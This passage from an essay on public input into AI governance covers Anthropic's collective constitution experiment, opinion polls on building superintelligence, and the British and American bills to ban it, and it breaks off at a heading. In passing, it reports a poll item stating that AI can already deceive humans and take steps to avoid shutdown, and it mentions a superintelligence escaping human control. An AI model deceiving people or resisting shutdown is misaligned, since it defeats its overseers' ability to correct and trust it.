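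| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants | Score | In the constitution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| 95% | 50% | 79% | 0.48 | No |

The second statement is more popular than the first but fails because the smaller group likes it less. A statement that four in five people support can lose, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. But the process protects only minorities large enough to form their own group. Wheelchair users, for example, might vote differently from everyone else on one statement and much like their neighbours on the other thirty, and Polis would not put them in a separate group.

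### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, following criteria agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and statements it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. This left 275, about a quarter of the total. One of the statements it removed would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI. That statement was about who should have access to AI, and the exercise dealt only with what the AI should say.

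Anthropic's researchers then counted 95 distinct ideas in the company's own constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They chose this number because they did not know whether the training would work with a much longer list. The consensus a public statement needed to be included therefore depended on how many ideas Anthropic's constitution contained.

Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

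About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Statements that failed for lack of general support included "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister".

Two others failed because the groups disagreed about them. Under one, the AI would have put the common good before individual rights, and under the other, individual liberty before collective welfare. The political left and right have argued about roughly this question for two centuries. A method that keeps only what both sides accept will leave such questions out, and somebody still has to decide how the AI handles them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

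### Did the public's model behave differently?

In Constitutional AI, the training method that Anthropic used, a grading model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the trainers use these choices to reward the chatbot. The principles are in ordinary English, so anyone can argue about them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* counts this as an advantage over relying on the opaque choices of paid raters.

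Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's and one with the standard version. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, though Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the difference small.

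People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report that the standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, measured on the Elo scale used in chess, and call the gap only just statistically significant. Anthropic's announcement had reported no significant difference. On the usual version of the scale, a 22-point gap means that people preferred the standard model about 53 times in 100, so the difference is small even if it is real.

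More surprisingly, the public's model matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys slightly less closely than the standard model did, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. Their explanation seems reasonable, since people can want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are. The result also shows that "reflecting the public" can mean following its instructions or sharing its views, and that the two can conflict.

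Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed its constitution, and they admitted that the prompts used in training did not always suit the public's principles. Anthropic added that the team might not have managed the training without close help from the people who had invented the method.

### What reached Claude

The public's model was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from this research. People who use Claude may have benefited from that, much as Denver's residents benefited from the credit institutions in Arnstein's example. But Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to adopt, and it could have adopted none.

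In January 2026 Anthropic published a completely new constitution for Claude, more than 35,000 tokens long (very roughly 25,000 words). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. The opening credits list five Anthropic employees, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and include thanks to colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outsiders named at the end are Catholic clergy: a Californian pastor with a degree in computer science and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

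The credits for Claude's constitution list Claude models as authors but mention no citizen panel or public vote. The public's opportunity to comment came after publication. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that publishing the text lets people "provide useful feedback".

Anthropic has a partial defence, because nobody could assemble a long, connected argument about an AI's character from 275 one-line statements. The Polis method suited the old constitution, a list of principles, much better than it would suit this one. But a representative group could have read a draft over a few weekends and objected to parts of it, as the bishop presumably did.

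### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

Participants in Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, held in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, talked to each other, unlike those in the Polis exercise. Over 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States filled in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discussed it online in small groups, questioned experts and then filled in the questionnaire again. This let the organizers see which opinions changed after people heard the arguments. The organizers asked how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem, and Meta decided what to do with the answers.

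The Collective Intelligence Project began its Global Dialogues in 2024. Each round asks around a thousand people in dozens of countries about their hopes, fears and experiences of AI. OpenAI's grant teams had found that opinions change quickly, and repeating the rounds helps with that problem. No single company sets the agenda, but no company has promised to act on the results.

None of OpenAI's eight suggested questions was about whether to build more powerful AI. Nor did the companies ask this in Anthropic's request for chatbot rules, OpenAI's ranking task or Meta's forum. A participant in Anthropic's exercise could have typed "Do not build this", and a few may have typed something like it. But the method could only use statements that fit the form "Choose the response that...", so it could not use an objection to building the chatbot at all.

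### Is it market research?

OpenAI's 2025 survey was more like market research than democracy, because participants gave their preferences and the company made the decisions. The participants came from a recruited panel, the company wrote the options, and its staff weighed the results against product plans and safety policy. The public's role in Anthropic's exercise was also limited. Ovadya and colleagues rated it L1, one step above no public role at all.

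Comparing these exercises to market research is a little unfair to the companies. Market researchers usually keep their data secret and want to know what will sell, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published their data and asked about fairness, honesty and the treatment of minorities. Anthropic also published mistakes that a company seeking only good publicity would probably have left out, including an early version of the model that answered "hey" with an apology for its harmful behaviour.

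OpenAI warned its grant applicants about "participation washing", in which an organization consults people to look democratic while it goes on as before. Whether a company is doing this depends partly on what it later claims. OpenAI can accurately say that a thousand people helped it clarify its rules on political content, but it would be claiming far more than those people had a chance to do if it said that humanity is shaping superintelligence.

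Supporters can make a good case that somebody has to develop the methods first. OpenAI told applicants that the answers mattered less than improving the process. Companies funded much of the work showing that people recruited online tend to be optimistic, that people can find common ground on vaccines, and that a chatbot can help them express their values. These findings would help a government that wanted to consult the world about superintelligence in 2028.

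But some of the methods depend on the kind of question they were made for. Suppose that Polis participants voted on the statement "Companies should build superintelligence", and that 80% of one group and 30% of the other agreed. The score would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, far below the threshold. If the rest of each group disagreed, the opposite statement would score 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and also fail. The result would be no consensus, and the companies would continue building.

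Chatbot rules can leave out a statement people disagree on with little harm, but leaving out the question of whether to build superintelligence favours whoever is already building it. Someone would have to decide beforehand what happens if people don't agree, and that decision could matter more than the votes. Deliberation like that in Meta's forum would be easier to apply to superintelligence, because people can discuss a yes-or-no question as thoroughly as any other.

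Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed public input into "organizational or governance decisions". They wrote that their work could do harm if it drew attention away from such decisions or if someone presented their method as wholly suitable for them.

### Public Constitutional AI

Two proposals by legal scholars would give public input more force. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes keeping Anthropic's technique but having citizens, rather than the company, draft the constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers of all frontier models in the country, government or private, would then have to train them on this constitution, or at least have strong incentives to do so.

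Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that someone is exercising it rightfully. He thinks AI lacks legitimacy for two reasons. It is opaque, so people cannot follow the reasons for its decisions. It also does not belong to any political community, so its rules do not come from people who share institutions and argue with each other about how to live. A published constitution helps with the first problem, at least for a system's general rules, even if a company writes it. He thinks the community has to write the rules itself to solve the second.

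In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri uses Meta's Oversight Board to show why better procedure is not enough to make a company's power legitimate. The board gives reasons and hears appeals, which can make individual rulings fairer but cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A company that consulted 100,000 people about its chatbot every year and did everything they asked would have the same problem, because it would still have appointed itself to run the consultation.

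Abiri also proposes "AI courts", which would decide difficult cases and give developers rulings to train their models on. They would help with a weakness of Anthropic's experiment, where nobody told the model what to do when two principles conflicted. For example, if a constitution required an AI both to respect privacy and to prevent harm, a court could rule on whether the AI should warn a woman that her husband has been asking about untraceable poisons.

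Enforcement would be harder, because a regulator would need to check that a model follows the public's constitution, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this even for a small model whose training they controlled. Abiri acknowledges relying on two unproven premises, that AI will transform power relationships and that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim.

His proposal would do well on most of the five-part test. Citizens would decide before a model is trained, and the law would bind the company. But they would decide only how models behave, not which models exist. A public constitution could require an AI to refuse to help design its successor, which would slow down a company that relies on AI to do its research, but the company's human employees could still design one. To prevent that, the legislature would have to write a rule for companies, which it could do if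 it has the power to require a constitution.

If Germans and Americans write different constitutions, a company can train a different version of its model for each of them, and both publics get a chatbot they find legitimate. But a superintelligence that escaped human control would affect people in both countries, whichever constitution it had been trained on.

### Frazier's council

How much say outsiders should have in Claude's constitution is also an open question. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the constitution's importance depends partly on who gets a role in shaping it. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes about AI policy, has proposed a 100-member council tied to federal procurement, the government's purchasing decisions. Public input could then affect a company's income without a law that regulates every model.

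The US government has used procurement to influence private companies before. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, a rule that covered firms employing around a fifth of the country's workers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his order's definitions of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. So the government already uses its purchases to influence the values of AI models. A council could move some of that influence from the White House to a wider group of people.

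The council's effect would depend on whether agencies had to follow its decisions or only listen to them. If an official could buy a model that the council had rejected, the council would be another consultation. A later president could also abolish a council that existed only by executive order, just as President Trump revoked Johnson's order with one of his own in January 2025. The council would be more secure if Congress created it by statute.

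Even a binding council would have power only over companies that want to sell to the government. That power might be enough to change how a chatbot talks about elections, because a company would rather adjust a model than lose the Pentagon as a customer. It would be much less useful against a company that kept its most capable model in-house to do AI research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, because the council would have no sale to block.

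## What do people say when they are asked about building superintelligence?

Pollsters have asked people, mostly in the United States, whether anyone should build superintelligence, a question the AI companies' exercises never asked participants. Most respondents don't want it, or don't want it yet, but the size of the majority depends heavily on which other answers the pollster offers.

### The poll released with the Statement

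In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence, which made strong public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban it proposed. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description, included in the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The description also said that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

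Respondents then chose how such AI should be developed:

- 30% said never.
- 34% said only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.
- 16% gave answers that Bryson Gillette classed as "ambiguous".
- 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The first two groups make up the 64% that the institute publicized. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported them separately, which is more informative because the two groups agree only while nobody can show that superintelligence is safe. If scientists did show this, the 34% would have the confirmation they asked for. Together with the 16% who already want it built, they would be half the country. So the poll shows a clear majority against building superintelligence today and a possible majority for building it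 later.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed more than the poll supports. "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", he said in the press release that Hardin wrote. Only 5% had chosen "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% include roughly 11% who were happy with normal business processes, as well as everyone whose answer was ambiguous or unsure. The institute also described the 5% as the supporters of the status quo, though people who chose normal business processes might well have thought they were choosing it. Even with them included, support comes to only 16%, which was already a strong result for the institute without exaggeration.

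### American polls in 2026

Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again at the end of September 2026, in a survey of 1,000 registered voters. The survey described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The change from 64% in the first survey to 58% is not good evidence that opposition softened, because the first survey covered all adults and offered the option of waiting for proof of safety. A voter who wants to wait could reasonably say either that she opposes building it or that she doesn't.

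Independent pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC got similar results in the autumn, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

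In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their view. Of those surveyed, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

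### How wording moves the answer

"Pause until it is safe" can look like a majority view or a minority one, depending on the alternatives:

| What respondents were answering | Result | Poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support or oppose an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support | Bryson Gillette, 2025 |
| Choose how superhuman AI should be developed, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% never, or only once confirmed safe | Bryson Gillette, 2025 |
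| Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Mousicos, 2026 |
| Choose one of four options for the pace of powerful AI | 30% stop until evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University, 2026 |

A majority in Bryson Gillette's poll supported an immediate pause when asked about it alone. When Quinnipiac offered both a pause and a slowdown, more people chose the slowdown. The two polls were a year apart and their wording differed in other ways, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap. But Bryson Gillette's figures suggest that many people accept both approaches. In that poll, 64% supported an immediate pause and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. Some of them may have had in mind a pause followed by slow development, and others may have liked any proposal that sounded careful.

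Agree-or-disagree questions produce even larger majorities, partly because many people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* used this format with 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and 82% agreed that companies should have to prove they can control an AI smarter than people before they build one. That is 18 points more than chose "never" or "only once safe" from Bryson Gillette's list. The AI Policy Institute favours stronger regulation, but an opponent of regulation could use the format the same way by asking people to agree that America should lead the world in curing cancer with AI.

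In a British poll that ControlAI commissioned from the polling company YouGov in January 2025, support fell as the proposals got stricter. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 87% supported a safety regime for AI development, 71% supported licensing, and 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Support for the ban was 27 points lower than for the safety regime, perhaps because hardly anyone objects to safety in general, but it was still a comfortable majority.

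Questions about danger vary just as much. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In October, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked how large various risks were, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is closer to Quinnipiac's 38% than to its 73%, but all these results are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

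Answers are harder to interpret when a question combines several proposals. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, which combines a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence. A voter who wanted only the pause might still back the whole bill, so the 68% may include people who don't support the ban.

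### The arguments about China and about curing disease

Amodei's best argument against a refusal was that another country might build superintelligence anyway. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, tested a version of this argument in an older survey by asking the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Afterwards, 33% preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this a 14% increase, presumably meaning percentage points, which would put the starting share at about 19%. That is a large effect for a single argument, though two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option.

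Other pollsters found majorities for caution even when the question mentioned competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that when voters had to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

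Americans care about international competition in AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the US to lead the world in developing AI. But in the autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told a reporter that she didn't see why America had to do something just because China was doing it.

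Amodei has in mind a scenario where an authoritarian government gets the first superintelligence and perhaps a permanent advantage. That is worse than falling behind in chips or chatbots, so voters who accept the milder risk might not accept this one. They might also answer differently if the choice included a treaty that bound China too.

Most people consider medical benefits a good reason to develop advanced AI, but many of them still oppose developing it before it is proven safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a 2025 Bryson Gillette poll in which 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human professionals. In the same poll, 57% wanted such AI never developed, or only once proven safe, so at least 40% must have held both views.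 Respondents were less enthusiastic about the larger benefits promised from superhuman AI, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it. To measure how much the promise of cures changes opinion, a pollster would have to mention it to only a random half of respondents.

### Britain and China

Britons were sceptical before the Statement. In Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024), 21% of British adults thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The other 79% presumably included some people with no view. 40% of adults did not know that leading AI labs were trying to create one.

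Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI in general. A University College London survey found attitudes in China "strikingly positive", with fewer than 10% worried that AI would lead to fewer job openings, according to South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026). Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* cites Stanford University figures in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans. It warns that optimism and fear can look identical from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, because people who are afraid of being left behind may also embrace a technology.

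These answers don't show whether Chinese people would want superintelligence, because a person can like translation apps and delivery robots without wanting a machine that outthinks the government. The closest evidence is *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI*, a 2024 survey in which 61% of respondents believed that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Students at elite universities are a small and unusual group, though some of them will probably work on AI or regulate it.

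Respondents in an authoritarian state may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) describes how hard it generally is to track opinion in mainland China, although the foreign policy survey it reports found varied views. A claim that humanity rejects superintelligence would need better evidence from China, which has about a sixth of the world's people.

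### How firm are these opinions?

In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI could already do. Among those who scored highest, 72% wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it is safe, or never, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. People who were already alarmed had an advantage on the test, because the correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. The gap therefore may not show that informed people are more cautious.

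People who wanted superhuman AI developed normally or as fast as possible tended to claim more knowledge of AI than others did. In this group, 36% said their knowledge was advanced or expert, and 22% worked in tech. Some of them do know more than average, but they may also have more to gain.

Quinnipiac found that about 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in both March and September 2026, despite the warnings about rogue AI agents in between. The figure was 44% in April 2025. The share who think AI is developing too fast may have grown over a longer period. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports an earlier survey in which 30% thought the pace was fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% thought it too slow, which leaves just under half for "too fast".

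Party loyalty could still change this. If the parties take clearer sides on AI, some voters will probably follow them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, starting from the observation that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

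None of these polls gave people a weekend to study the question, and studying a question can change people's answers a great deal. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas invited random samples of customers to read balanced briefings and question experts about where the state should get its power. According to James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the method, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. This result doesn't show which way opinion on superintelligence would move. People might become more worried after learning how little control researchers have, or less worried after meeting some of the researchers.

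### What Americans voted on in November 2026

AI mattered in the midterm elections mainly because of datacenters. They were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities in every state with a contested Senate race opposed having one in their community.

This opposition helped Democratic candidates. Some of them, such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had made datacenters central to their campaigns. But most Republican voters also opposed a local datacenter and voted Republican anyway. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that voters dislike datacenters, but not that they had told her how to vote on superintelligence.

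Some places also voted on datacenters. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes these local measures as the closest AI came to being on the ballot. Opponents of datacenters won most of them, although 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. The restrictions ranged from outright bans to permit and zoning rules.

Where the measure was a ban, voters could do what the townspeople with the power station could not, which was to refuse the building before anyone built it, with a binding result. But they were voting on where to put datacenters, not on how capable an AI may become. CBS found that concerns about the environment and local resources fuelled the opposition, and that more people expected datacenters to be good for local tax revenue than bad for it. People might vote no because of the noise, or yes because the school needs a new roof,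 whether they want superintelligence or fear it.

The motives do overlap, because people who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose a local datacenter. If enough towns refused datacenters, companies might find it harder to get the computing power they need for superintelligence. But they could also build elsewhere, including in countries where Ohio voters have no say. Cato mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's datacenters in Malaysia.

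### Do the polls amount to a mandate?

In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of respondents said no or not yet to building superintelligence. The institute wrote that the poll "signals a clear mandate" for caution, but the poll was not binding and had no consequences for any AI company.

The polls are better evidence against the opposite claim, that the public has already accepted superintelligence. Pollsters with different sponsors and wording found that only minorities supported moving fast, even after a reminder about China. A company that claimed to have the American public's support for building superintelligence would have to explain why these results are misleading.

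The survey results also support part of Lovely's prediction that the public would refuse if asked. Americans would probably vote against letting companies build superintelligence now, if "not until it is safe" were on the ballot. A permanent ban would be much harder to pass, since only 30% said "never". If scientists had certified a design before the vote, the public might well approve building it.

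A referendum would make people consider drawbacks that a pollster can leave out. Voters would need to know who would enforce a ban, what would happen if China refused to join, and how long their parents might wait for a cancer treatment. Those who wanted to build superintelligence would need an honest estimate of the chance of disaster.

The 2025 poll asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. They most often named international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientists, and AI companies came fourth. Respondents may want experts to judge whether it is safe without wanting to give up the final decision. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

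## What have legislatures decided so far?

As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have voted specifically to permit, fund or forbid superintelligence. Members of the British Parliament and the US Congress have introduced bills to ban it, but neither bill has become law. Existing AI laws require developers to take precautions and publish their safety plans, but companies still decide whether to build superintelligence.

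### The British bill

In October 2025, a peer asked what powers the British government was considering over superintelligent AI. Two weeks later, the minister replied that the possibility of such AI "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules already applied to AI (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a short House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Debates of this type end without a vote.

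Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than a year later there was still no bill. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained about the delay and urged the government to keep its promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. His proposal goes further than the manifesto, which did not mention a ban.

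On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. He used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

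ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A system that outperformed every scientist alive could fall outside this definition if its makers convinced a court that it lacked these abilities. A much less intelligent system might meet the definition if it was very good at hacking.

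The bill would also control three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and report regularly to the Home Secretary.
- Skills, namely an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons and other high-risk technology without real human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
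- "Accelerants", starting with automated AI research. This would be a crime if the AI shaped the goals or methods of the research and no person had approved them before each important stage.

These controls would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. An individual who broke the ban, or who automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The ban also binds the Crown, so the British government could not run a secret project like the one Aschenbrenner expected in the United States.

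It would not reach far beyond Britain, however. Google DeepMind, based in London, would have to change a great deal, but a company that trained a model entirely in Texas would commit no offence.

### Who could relax the British ban?

ControlAI's draft does not let a minister license a superintelligence or suspend the ban. Parliament would have to pass another Act to lift the ban, so elected representatives would make that decision. A company's good intentions, such as wanting to cure cancer, would not be a defence.

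The Home Secretary would have more freedom over the precautions that developers must take. She would set them by regulation, and under the draft those regulations would become law unless either House voted against them, which hardly ever happens. The Commons last annulled a regulation this way in 1979. A minister who wanted to help the AI industry could therefore weaken the precautions with little risk of defeat.

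ControlAI's draft limits her powers. She would have to publish her reasons for thinking the precautions adequate and review them at least every six months. Some precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, would always be required. Deliberately making an AI better at one of the four skills would remain a crime whatever the regulations allowed.

The draft also contains mistakes, such as attaching the fine for ignoring the precautions to a subsection that creates no offence. Government lawyers would normally catch errors like this, but they work on bills the government supports.

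### The letter and the government's refusal

Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP. The signatories represented a wide range of opinion, but they made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses, and the peers among them were not elected.

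*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), published on the day of Sobel's speech, reported that ministers had already refused to support the ban but were "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security. They also rejected amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister shut down AI systems or datacenters in an emergency. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing the technology. This is a good argument against relying on a British ban alone, but Sobel's bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide one.

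ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes one version of the emergency power that defined superintelligence. ControlAI wrote that this could be the first such definition in law anywhere, which is some evidence that no earlier statute had dealt with the subject directly.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills come after other backbenchers' bills on Fridays, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". MPs had apparently not debated Sobel's bill by 18 November, when Davies (2026) announced, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, that the Plaid Cymru MP would open that debate. Without government support, the bill has very little chance of becoming law. Sobel argued for it partly on the grounds that it would force ministers to face the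 problem, and said he was one of more than 125 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's call for binding rules.

Burnham sounded much more worried by the end of the month. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027 on human control of AI, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

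10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes Prime Minister Burnham as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". That would give the public more influence than leaving it to chief executives. But a British prime minister can sign a political declaration without asking Parliament, and Burnham did not promise a vote on this one.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

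Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September. But on that day *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text had not been released.

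Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between their one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* and the bill's introduction. The summary included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could have argued that chatbots already on sale met that description. The introduced bill instead covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. That bar is still lower than far outperforming humans at nearly everything, so the bill would probably ban some systems that most researchers would call AGI.

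The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", defined as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. Researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover all the leading companies' main models.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would watch for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face legal action to dissolve them, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

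### Lifting the ban and ending the pause

Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass a new law to lift the proposed ban on superintelligence. Both chambers would have to approve the law, and the President would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, without another vote in Congress. After that, the department would issue charters to companies that build or sell advanced AI, and no company could release an advanced system without federal approval. Voters would influence these decisions only indirectly, by electing the President who chooses the department's head and the senators who confirm the choice.

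This gives the President a lot of power over the pause. A President who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted to beat China could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules. In March 2026, Sanders had introduced a stricter bill that would impose a moratorium on new AI datacenters. Under that bill, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium could end only through legislation that "expressly terminates" it.

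Leaving lesser systems to a department is reasonable, since Congress cannot examine every new model, but someone has to decide which systems are lesser. Suppose a company applies for a charter in 2029 for a model that beats most experts in medicine, law and programming but is mediocre at managing people. If officials judge whether it exceeds human performance in "most domains", they could divide human work into enough domains to approve a system that Congress meant to forbid. A court could overrule them, but judges often hesitate to overturn technical findings.

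### Prospects after the midterms

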